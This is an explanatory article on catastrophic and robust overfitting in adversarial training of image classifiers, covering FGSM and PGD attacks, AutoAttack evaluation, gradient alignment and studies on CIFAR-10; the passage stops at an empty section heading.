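# Catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting in adversarial training

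## Adversarial training and the two gaps that can open in it

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier, usually an image classifier, resistant to small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs. An attack alters each training input, within a set limit, to raise the classifier's loss, and the classifier learns from the altered input. This training can fail in two ways. In catastrophic overfitting, a model trained against a one-step attack, which takes little compute, abruptly loses its resistance to stronger attacks, even on its own training images. In robust overfitting, a model keeps improving on attacked training images while it gets worse on attacked images from outside the training set. Only robust overfitting is overfitting in the usual sense, in which a model fits its training data at the expense of new data. In catastrophic overfitting, the model instead fits one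 particular attack.

### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered images of handwritten digits in this way, and a network trained only on ordinary digits classified just 10.6% of the altered ones correctly. They traced the weakness to the near-linear behaviour of neural networks. In a linear model with $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$, moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs.

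CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 photographs of that size in ten classes, and researchers have used it for most of the work on both failures. The limit $\varepsilon$, called the perturbation radius, is usually 8/255 for this dataset. On a scale from 0 to 1, each colour value may therefore move by at most 8 of the 255 steps of an ordinary digital image, or about 3% of the range.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem, and later work has mostly kept their formulation:

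$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights of the network and $\delta$ the change to the image. The condition $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ means that every entry of $\delta$ lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The loss $L$ grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of images.

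The inner maximisation keeps the weights fixed and searches for the change to the image that raises the loss most, which is the same task as attacking the network. The outer minimisation keeps that change fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Training alternates between the two on each small batch of images. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, gives some reason to expect this to work, because for smooth functions the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, and the attack finds only an approximate worst case, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily.

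If the inner maximum were exact and small for an image, no permitted change could fool the network on that image. In practice, training uses the highest loss a particular attack finds instead of the true maximum, and a finite training set instead of the whole distribution of images. Either substitution can leave a model less robust than its training figures suggest.

### Three attacks and their cost

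The simplest way to approximate the inner maximum is to pretend that the loss is linear around the image:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ records how the loss responds to a small change in each input value. To make the right-hand side as large as possible, each entry of $\delta$ should go to its limit in the direction of the gradient's sign, and the loss then rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

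1. Compute $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$.
2. Set $\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g)$ and train on $x+\delta$.

FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation for logistic regression but only approximates it for a deep network. Carlini and Wagner stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that FGSM was meant to be fast rather than optimal.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived FGSM for training by adding a random start:

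1. Draw each entry of $\delta$ at random from the interval $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$.
2. Compute $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$.
3. Add $\alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g)$ to $\delta$, clip every entry back into $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$, and train on $x+\delta$.

The step size $\alpha$ no longer has to equal the radius. Wong and colleagues tried 8/255 and then preferred 10/255. With the larger step, a pixel perturbation that starts at −6/255 and moves upward ends at +4/255, while one that starts at +3/255 reaches +13/255 and is clipped to +8/255. Plain FGSM would have moved both to +8/255.

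Projected gradient descent with $k$ steps, or PGD-$k$, repeats the same move with a smaller step and a fresh gradient each time:

1. Start from a random $\delta$ inside $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$.
2. Compute $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$, add $\alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g)$ to $\delta$, and clip.
3. Repeat step 2 until it has run $k$ times, then train on $x+\delta$.

All three attacks normally also keep the altered image within the valid range of pixel values. Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255, and *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) used ten steps of the same size. Four such steps are enough to go from the centre of the range of allowed perturbations to its edge, so the attack has several more in which to change direction if the gradient changes. FGSM can't change direction because it uses only the gradient at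 its starting point. Adversarial training is called single-step when its attack takes one gradient step and multi-step when it takes several.

The extra steps add computation. Each attack step needs one gradient computation (a forward and a backward pass through the network), and the weight update needs another.

| Training attack | Steps and step size | Gradient computations per weight update |
|---|---|---|
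| None (ordinary training) | none | 1 |
| FGSM | 1 of 8/255 | 2 |
| FGSM with random start | 1 of 8/255 or 10/255 | 2 |
| PGD-7 | 7 of 2/255 | 8 |
| PGD-10 | 10 of 2/255 | 11 |

Wong and colleagues estimate that PGD training takes $k$ times as much computation as ordinary training, but this omits the pass for the weight update. Counting that pass gives the $k+1$ in the table, which fits their timings. An epoch (one run through the training images) took 104.94 seconds with PGD-7 and 25.36 seconds with random-start FGSM on the same hardware, a ratio of 4.1, close to the 4 expected from the table. Single-step training is therefore appealing. A network reached 45% accuracy against a strong PGD attack in about 6 minutes with FGSM, compared with about 17 minutes with PGD-7.

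### Data splits, checkpoints and the learning rate

Training updates the network's weights using only the training images. Validation images are for decisions such as when to stop, and test images are for the final measurement. CIFAR-10 comes with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images but no validation set, so researchers who want one have to take it from the training images. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000.

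A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest robust accuracy, which is the share of images the network still classifies correctly under a named attack. The final checkpoint holds the weights at the end of training. Papers differ slightly in how they define both. Rice and colleagues, for example, average the last five epochs for their final figure, and in most of their results they pick the best checkpoint by its accuracy on the test images. This inflates the result because the test set influences the choice of model, but the effect was small in their case. The checkpoint with the best test result reached 53.3% under PGD-10, and the one they chose with the 1,000 validation images reached 53.1%. Goodfellow and colleagues chose a stopping point by accuracy on attacked validation images in 2014, before either failure had a name,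 after they noticed that the error on clean validation images had gone flat while the error on attacked ones was still changing.

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Most training recipes start with a large rate and lower it later (learning-rate decay) so that the network can settle into a good solution. The standard schedule of Rice and colleagues runs for 200 epochs, starting at 0.1 and dividing the rate by ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Wong and colleagues used a cyclic schedule for their fast runs, in which the rate rises linearly from zero to a maximum of 0.2 and then falls back to zero, all within 15 to 30 epochs. The two schedules give a model very different amounts of time at a low learning rate, which matters for the slow decline in multi-step training.

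### Why the measuring attack has to be strong

*Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) defines robustness as accuracy on attacked test data when the attacker knows everything about the model. No practical attack finds every adversarial example, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, and it can be well above it. For one CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, accuracy fell from 87.3% on clean test images to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20, with all attacks at a radius of 8/255.

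Adding steps does not fix every weakness of PGD. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point to the fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to move in. This is one form of gradient masking, in which the model's gradients mislead gradient-based attacks and make it look more robust than it is. The error can be large. A defence that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019 had a clean accuracy of 81.30% on CIFAR-10 and 79.67% under an improved PGD attack that still used cross-entropy, but a wider set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

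That wider set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled as a standard test that needs no tuning for each new model. It has four parts:

- a version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes, starting at twice the radius and halving the step when progress stalls, with the cross-entropy loss;
- the same method with a loss built from ratios between class scores, so that multiplying all the scores by a constant does not affect it;
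- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision;
- Square Attack, which uses random search and needs no gradients at all.

AutoAttack counts an image as robustly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models without random components, and in all but one case the accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. In 13 cases the drop was more than 10 percentage points. The accuracy of an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, and that of one from Rice and colleagues fell from 58% to 53.42%. Adversarial training thus held up far better than many rival defences, though its published figures were still somewhat too high.

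Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. Similarly, the public leaderboard RobustBench lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the best known estimate. It had more than 120 defended models by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). AutoAttack is also slow. By a count from Croce and Hein's settings, an image that withstands every attack in it takes up to 1,900 gradient-based iterations and 5,000 further queries to the model. Running it after every epoch is rarely practical, so learning curves usually show accuracy under a PGD attack of modest length.

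### The attack gap and the robust generalization gap

Write $T$ for the attack that a model trains against and $S$ for a stronger attack with the same radius. Let $A_{\text{train}}(T)$ be the model's accuracy on training images under attack $T$, and likewise for the other combinations of data and attack. The attack gap is accuracy under the training attack minus accuracy under the stronger attack, on the same data:

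$$\text{attack gap} = A_{\text{train}}(T) - A_{\text{train}}(S)$$

The attack gap measures how much the training attack misses. It can also be computed on test data. Mądry and colleagues' network, trained against PGD-7, had an attack gap of 4.2 points on the test set with PGD-20 as the stronger attack.

The robust generalization gap keeps the attack fixed and changes the data. It is accuracy on training images minus accuracy on test images, both under the stronger attack:

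$$\text{robust generalization gap} = A_{\text{train}}(S) - A_{\text{test}}(S)$$

Adding the two makes the middle term cancel:

$$A_{\text{train}}(T) - A_{\text{test}}(S) = \text{attack gap} + \text{robust generalization gap}$$

The left-hand side is the difference between the accuracy in a typical training log and the accuracy in a careful final test. The identity is arithmetic, not a finding from any paper, and it holds for every model provided that all the accuracies come from the same weights and the attack gap is measured on training data.

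Suppose a model scores 90% on training images under its training attack and 45% on test images under AutoAttack. The 45-point difference could be a 42-point attack gap and a 3-point robust generalization gap, which would mean the training attack was too weak. It could also be the reverse, which would mean the model's robustness does not carry over to new images. Telling these cases apart requires measuring accuracy on the training images under AutoAttack.

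Some robust generalization gap is normal, and it can widen harmlessly when accuracy on attacked training images rises faster than accuracy on attacked test images. In robust overfitting, a term from Rice and colleagues, the gap widens while accuracy on attacked test images falls. In catastrophic overfitting, named by Wong and colleagues, the attack gap opens suddenly. The model still resists its training attack, but its accuracy under strong attacks collapses on both training and test images.

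## The sudden collapse in single-step training

Before 2020, most researchers considered FGSM too weak for adversarial training, because networks trained on FGSM images usually had almost no accuracy under PGD. Wong and colleagues found that in many of these failures, the network first became reasonably robust and then lost that robustness within a couple of epochs. They named this collapse catastrophic overfitting and suggested that it was why earlier attempts had failed.

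### The experiment behind the name

Wong and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18, an 18-layer network common in work on CIFAR-10, for 30 epochs at a radius of 8/255. They varied FGSM's starting point and step size. They then tested each network with a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts, and an image counted as robust only if all ten attempts failed. The figures are averages over three random seeds, which determine the initial weights, the order of the training images and the random starts of the attack.

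| Starting point of the attack | Step size | Clean test accuracy | Test accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (plain FGSM) | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

PGD-7 training with a similar fast recipe reached 82.46% accuracy on clean images and 50.69% under PGD. Both collapsed versions have clean accuracy above 85%, so a test on clean images would not have revealed the collapse.

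The step of 16/255 fails despite the random start because it cancels the randomness. Wherever a pixel's perturbation starts between −8/255 and 8/255, a move of 16/255 takes it to the limit or past it, and clipping leaves it at exactly −8/255 or 8/255, as in plain FGSM. Wong and colleagues suspected that this lack of variety caused the collapse.

When a network fully collapses, its accuracy under PGD falls to 0% on the training images as well as the test images, so it has no robust generalization gap. The drop from the high accuracy logged during training to 0% in the final test comes entirely from the attack gap, meaning the switch from the single-step training attack to PGD.

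Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, described what appears to be the same failure at about the same time, without using the name. They trained a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and tracked the loss on FGSM images divided by the loss on the unaltered images. A ratio above 1 means the attack makes the images harder to classify. In single-step training, the ratio rose, then fell quickly, and dropped below 1 after about 2,000 weight updates. From then on, the attack made the images easier to classify. In multi-step training, the ratio rose and then levelled off.

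### Accuracy before, during and after the collapse

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, tracked a 200-epoch run of plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. At around epoch 13, test accuracy under PGD-10 fell abruptly, while accuracy under FGSM jumped on both training and test images. Because the jump also appeared on test images, they concluded that the network had overfitted to FGSM, the weaker attack, and not to the training set.

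They then returned to the weights from epoch 12 and trained for four more epochs of 196 batches each, this time measuring by batch. The network stayed robust for about 140 batches. Over the next 250 or so, a little more than one epoch, its test accuracy under PGD-10 fell to zero, while its accuracy on images with FGSM perturbations of various lengths rose. PGD-10 accuracy stayed at zero for the rest of the run.

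A faint warning sign may precede the collapse. According to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the single-step attack already lowers the loss on a few training images before the collapse, although it normally raises the loss.

A model can recover from a first collapse and then collapse again. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, trained for 200 epochs using FGSM with a random start and a step of 10/255. Accuracy under PGD-7 on the training images collapsed at epoch 22, recovered between epochs 45 and 72, and then collapsed for good. In one epoch around the final collapse, accuracy under PGD-7 began to drop after about 240 batches, while accuracy under FGSM rose. They summarize the phenomenon as accuracy under PGD going to 0% and accuracy under FGSM going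 to 100%.

The trained networks of Kim and colleagues had the following accuracies on test images, averaged over three seeds:

| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM, collapsed | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD-7 | 84.4% | 51.5% | 40.5% | 39.4% |

The collapsed network does better on images attacked with FGSM than on clean ones. Kim and colleagues found that it classified 84.4% of the test set correctly both before and after FGSM. The attack broke almost none of the correct classifications, and it corrected a further 10.7% of images that the network had got wrong. A likely reason is that FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label, which the network can learn to use during training. The effect was larger on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset of small photographs,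 where the collapsed network scored 26.2% on clean images and 49.0% under FGSM.

Kim and colleagues also tested the collapsed CIFAR-10 network on PGD images computed on a different, ordinarily trained network. It classified 80.8% of them correctly, so attacks transferred from another model would not have exposed the failure either.

The failure also occurred when Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained with one step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates where the nearest decision boundary lies and moves the image just past it. Its perturbations vary in length from image to image, whereas plain FGSM always uses the full radius. Robust accuracy began to fall at around epoch 36 and reached zero by about epoch 65. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli suggest that the collapse was slower than with FGSM because DeepFool's perturbations shrank as training continued.

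### Pan's measurements by batch

Curves with one point per epoch are too coarse to show the order of events. In the preprint *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches, or every 25 for a closer look. The training recipe, which Pan and Yao (2026) had applied to about twenty fast training methods in *FastAT Benchmark*, has 100 epochs, a learning rate that rises once and then falls, and 1,000 validation images. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 with each of three seeds.

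Measured once per epoch, validation accuracy under PGD-10 went from 45% to 0.5% between one epoch and the next. The closer look showed that the steep part of the fall took about 75 batches, or a fifth of an epoch. Pan compared the last robust checkpoint in the 100-batch series with the one after it:

| Measurement | Last robust checkpoint | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
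| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between training-attack and PGD-10 directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The cosine measures how closely the direction of the one-step attack matches that of a stronger one. It is 1 when both attacks change the image in the same direction and 0 when their directions are perpendicular. By the later checkpoint, the FGSM direction had become very different from the PGD direction.

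When Pan measured every 50 batches, the cosine similarity between the attacks fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over about 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD-10 dropped. Accuracy under PGD-3, a weaker attack that takes three steps of 2/255, was misleading because it rose to 86% while PGD-10 was defeating the network.

Images also failed at different times. Pan attacked the same 1,000 validation images at each checkpoint and counted an image as lost once the attack had succeeded at three checkpoints in a row. Of the images that were robust at the start, 16% were lost at least 100 batches before the median image. Most of these were images that the network had classified correctly by a narrow margin. A second, independently trained network lost images in a similar order (rank correlation 0.48), so the order depends partly on the images themselves.

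### Weight drift as an explanation

Pan's explanation concerns the weights. Alongside the current weights $w$, the training recipe keeps an exponential moving average $\bar{w}$ of the weights from earlier batches. This average stayed robust through the whole event, with an accuracy of 44 to 46% under PGD-10. Pan took 12 pairs of current and averaged weights, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and tested the networks that lie on the straight line between them:

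$$w(t) = \bar{w} + t\,(w-\bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

At $t=0$ the network is the robust average, and at $t=1$ it is the current network. Pan recomputed the training attack at every point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every line and was no lower at the collapsed end. But for the pairs from after the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69 to 77% of its value, with most of the drop beyond $t \approx 0.6$.

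Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction in which the training loss is almost flat. For a direction $v$ in weight space and a learning rate $\eta$, one update moves the weights along $v$ by $-\eta\,\langle\nabla L, v\rangle$ on average, which is close to zero if the loss hardly changes along $v$. The updates then do almost nothing to bring the weights back, and random differences between batches can carry them further away. On this view, the network can stay collapsed even though the collapsed state is not a better solution to the training problem.

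The interpolation is good evidence that the training loss barely changes when the network loses robustness, but some of the flatness may come from the scale of the loss. The recipe's label smoothing lowers the target probability of the correct class from 1 to 0.64. With ten classes, the loss then cannot go below about 1.44, and a network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.30. If the interpolated loss included the smoothing, a change of 7.5% from 1.9 would cover about a sixth of that range, which is small next to the fall in robustness but not negligible.

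The random-drift part of the account is weaker. Pan argues that the average stays robust because random movements cancel out in it. That would be true of movements around a fixed point, but then the weights would not wander far. If the weights follow a random walk, their squared distance from the start grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the average's squared distance grows about a third as fast. The average's survival through the first 100 batches has a simpler explanation: its decay rate is 0.9995 per batch, so those batches make up only about 5% of it. Pan also reports that the drift in plain FGSM training, the method used in the detailed measurements, has a persistent direction and eventually pulls the average along. That is a different mechanism from random wandering.

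Pan also acknowledges that the experiments use few seeds, that the propositions about drift are informal, and that adding the batch-level measurements changed which seeds collapsed. The timing of the collapse and the disagreement between the attacks fit what Kim and colleagues and Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw, but the drift account comes from a single-author preprint and still needs independent tests.

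### Clean accuracy at the moment of collapse

Pan saw clean accuracy rise by 7 points during the collapse. Li, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Subspace Adversarial Training*, reported the opposite. When their random-start FGSM run collapsed at epoch 64, clean accuracy on the training images dropped sharply. They took this to mean that the network had stopped learning features that help on both clean and attacked images and had turned to the patterns that the attack adds.

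The drop at epoch 64 may have been temporary, since the same paper reports clean accuracy of 73.13% at the best checkpoint and 89.93% at the end of training. However, these checkpoints are many epochs apart, and the learning rate was cut between them, which could raise clean accuracy by itself.

Differences in measurement could also matter. Both networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using stored averages from earlier training batches. In adversarial training, those batches consist of attacked images. If the network's response to attacked images changes quickly, the stored averages may suit clean images badly for a while, making clean accuracy look worse than it would with recomputed averages. Pan recomputed the averages on 4,096 training images before each measurement. If Li and colleagues used the stored averages, this could explain part of the drop.

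The runs also differed. Li and colleagues measured training images in a run with a random start and a step of 10/255, while Pan measured validation images in a run with plain FGSM and label smoothing. Neither paper tests which of these differences is responsible. A rise in clean accuracy fits Pan's finding that FGSM had stopped working as an attack, because training on harmless perturbations is close to ordinary training. But such a rise is not a dependable sign of collapse. Kim and colleagues' collapsed network had a clean accuracy of 26.2% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 46.3% for a network trained with PGD-2.

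### What makes a collapse more likely

Collapse is more likely at larger radii, and a random start raises the radius at which it begins but does not prevent it. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's 200-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM collapsed at radii above 5/255, and FGSM with a random start and a step equal to the radius collapsed above 8/255. They cite slightly higher limits of 6/255 and 9/255 from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who used a cyclic learning rate and, with the random start, a step of 1.25 times the radius.

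Larger steps have a similar effect. With a random start, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw collapse at a radius of 8/255 once the step was larger than the radius, and at 16/255 once it was larger than half the radius. Both limits correspond to a step of 8/255, which suggests that the step's absolute size matters as well as its ratio to the radius. Wong and colleagues could use larger steps with their 30-epoch cyclic schedule. Robust accuracy improved up to a step of 10/255 but ended at 0% for steps above 11/255.

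The difference between these limits suggests that the training schedule matters. Li and colleagues compared two schedules for the same method, FGSM with a random start and a step of 10/255. On CIFAR-10, the final network had 45.69% accuracy under PGD-50 with the cyclic schedule and 0.00% with the standard 200-epoch schedule of Rice and colleagues. The comparison does not separate the effect of training length from that of the schedule's shape. In another test, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 just before epoch 64 delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The cyclic schedule also failed to prevent collapse on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. The best checkpoint there had 16.72% accuracy and the final one 0.00%.

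The collapse can come early or late, as these CIFAR-10 runs at a radius of 8/255 show:

| Run | Training attack | Planned length | Time of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli | Plain FGSM | 200 epochs | About epoch 13 |
| Pan, three seeds | Plain FGSM | 100 epochs | Epochs 19 to 21 |
| Kim and colleagues | FGSM, random start | 200 epochs | Epoch 22, then for good after epoch 72 |
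| Li and colleagues | FGSM, random start | 200 epochs | Epoch 64 |
| Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli | One-step DeepFool | 200 epochs | About epoch 36 to epoch 65 |

A training run of 15 or 30 epochs can end before a collapse that would occur in a longer run. The epoch at which one recipe collapses does not carry over to another, because their learning rates differ.

Collapse also depends heavily on chance. Wong and colleagues repeated an older version of random-start FGSM on MNIST with ten seeds. Its accuracy under PGD averaged 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36.06 points, so some runs were robust and others had almost no robustness. Their own version, which draws its starting point from the whole allowed range and takes a full step, averaged 86.21% with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

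Newer methods can also collapse. Pan's single-step method adds penalties for differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, but without a further safeguard, two of its four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. The collapsed runs scored 7.57% and 7.48% under AutoAttack, while the other two averaged 50.67%. In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, random-start FGSM averaged 43.09% under AutoAttack over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points, compared with 0.08 for PGD training. ELLE, a method meant to prevent collapse, averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27, which would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%.

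Most of these experiments use three seeds, which is too few to show that a method is safe. Pan calculates that a method with no collapses in four runs could still have a true collapse rate of up to 53%, at the 95% confidence level. By the same calculation, the limit for three runs is 63%.

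## Why the one-step attack stops working

Catastrophic overfitting occurs when FGSM no longer finds changes to the images that raise the network's loss. Training then continues on perturbations that do little harm, which doesn't maintain the network's resistance to stronger attacks. Researchers broadly agree on this description but have proposed many explanations for FGSM's sudden failure. Some concern the shape of the loss around each image, and others the training images or a small group of weights.

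### When a single step is enough

FGSM relies on a linear estimate of the loss. If the loss really were linear within the radius, the estimate would be exact and FGSM would reach the true maximum:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) = L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

Here $g$ is the gradient $\nabla_x L(x)$, and $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, state the condition in terms of the gradient. If the gradient is the same at every allowed perturbation, FGSM is optimal, and the extra steps of PGD do not make the attack stronger.

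A curved loss has a further term:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

FGSM uses the linear term of the loss's Taylor expansion and ignores the quadratic term, which depends on the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the image. Doubling the perturbation doubles the linear term but quadruples the quadratic term. This fits the finding that collapse begins only above a certain perturbation radius.

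An invented example shows how badly one step can miss. Take only the direction in which FGSM moves the image, and let $t$ be the distance moved in units of 1/255, from 0 (the clean image) to 8 (the full radius). Suppose the loss is

$$L(t) = 1 + \frac{t\,(7-t)}{10}$$

| Position $t$ | Slope of the loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean image) | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| 3.5 (worst point) | 0 | 2.225 |
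| 4 | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| 8 (FGSM) | −0.9 | 0.2 |

At the clean image the slope is 0.7, so the linear estimate of the loss at $t=8$ is $1 + 8 \times 0.7 = 6.6$. FGSM steps to that point, where the actual loss is 0.2, below the clean loss. PGD with a step of 2 moves from 0 to 2, where the slope is still positive, and then to 4, where it is negative, so it alternates between 2 and 4 from then on. PGD-10 ends at 4 with a loss of 2.2, close to the maximum of 2.225, and PGD-7 ends at 2 with a loss of 2.0.

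The usual cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. These losses therefore correspond to probabilities of 37% on the clean image, 82% on the FGSM image and 11% at the worst point. A training log would record only the FGSM value.

### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how close a network is to the linear case by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy:

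$$\text{gradient alignment} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\;\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x,y),\; \nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Each entry of $\eta$ is a random number between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The value is 1 if the loss is linear within the radius and about 0 if the two gradients are nearly perpendicular.

They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with FGSM, using Wong and colleagues' 30-epoch recipe. The network collapsed at around epoch 23, and all three measurements on test images changed together:

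| Measurement | Before the collapse | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so FGSM had been an almost perfect substitute for the stronger attack.

Alignment also helps explain why FGSM training works at first. An untrained ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.85. For a randomly initialised network with one convolutional layer, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that alignment is at least 0.5 at any radius, provided the network has enough filters and the image has enough patches. FGSM is therefore a good attack at the start of training, and the non-linearity has to develop later.

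### One filter that breaks the attack

To find the source of the non-linearity, Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, trained with FGSM at 10/255. A filter is a small grid of weights that responds to a particular pattern wherever it appears in the image. After the collapse, one filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that also amplifies pixel-level noise. Its weights and the weights applied to its output grew strongly, unlike those of the other three filters.

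The network uses ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and output zero otherwise. Only the units that are switched on contribute to the gradient with respect to the image. On a clean image, most of the Laplace filter's responses were negative, so most of its units were off. Faint random noise switched nearly half of them on, which gave the gradient many new terms. For a network with one filter, the alignment is

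$$\cos = \frac{\sum_i u_i^2\, a_i\, b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2\, a_i \;\cdot\; \sum_i u_i^2\, b_i}}$$

where $u_i$ is the output weight of unit $i$, $a_i$ is 1 if the unit is on for the clean image and 0 otherwise, and $b_i$ is the same for the noisy image. If the output weights are equal, and one unit is on for the clean image but 50 units, including that one, are on for the noisy image, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.14.

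Setting the Laplace filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, roughly its level before the collapse. This is direct evidence that one filter caused the non-linearity in this small network. However, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find such filters in deep networks, and restoring alignment does not necessarily restore robustness.

### Variety and length of the perturbations

Wong and colleagues had suspected that plain FGSM fails because its perturbations lack variety, since every entry is either $-\varepsilon$ or $\varepsilon$. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD-10 perturbations with every entry moved to $-\varepsilon$ or $\varepsilon$. The network reached 50.64% accuracy under a strong PGD attack, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training and 0.00% for FGSM. Perturbations limited to these two values are therefore harmless when computed over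 several steps.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter, which keeps the linear estimate more accurate. In the invented example, a single step of 4 would have reached a loss of 2.2. With a random start and a step of $\alpha$, the root-mean-square size of an entry is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}$$

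With a radius of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, a random start reduces the average perturbation size to about 7/255. If this reduction is why the random start helps, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should work about as well. With early stopping, it reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full 10/255 step.

Perturbation length can't be the whole explanation, though. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that plain FGSM still collapsed in their 200-epoch runs with a step of 6/255 or 7/255, but not with 5/255. They also stretched random-start perturbations to the length of plain FGSM's. At a radius of 8/255, networks trained this way stayed robust if the original step was at most three quarters of the radius, although plain FGSM perturbations of the same length led to 0% robust accuracy. Direction therefore matters too, and smaller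 steps gave perturbations closer to the random starting direction and farther from the direction of the gradient's sign.

In another test, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli computed the gradient at one random point but applied the step from a partly different one. The more the two points differed, the earlier the collapse came, even though the perturbations before it were almost equally varied. They concluded that none of the hypotheses they had examined, which concerned length, variety and coverage of the allowed range, fully explains the collapse.

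### The distorted decision boundary

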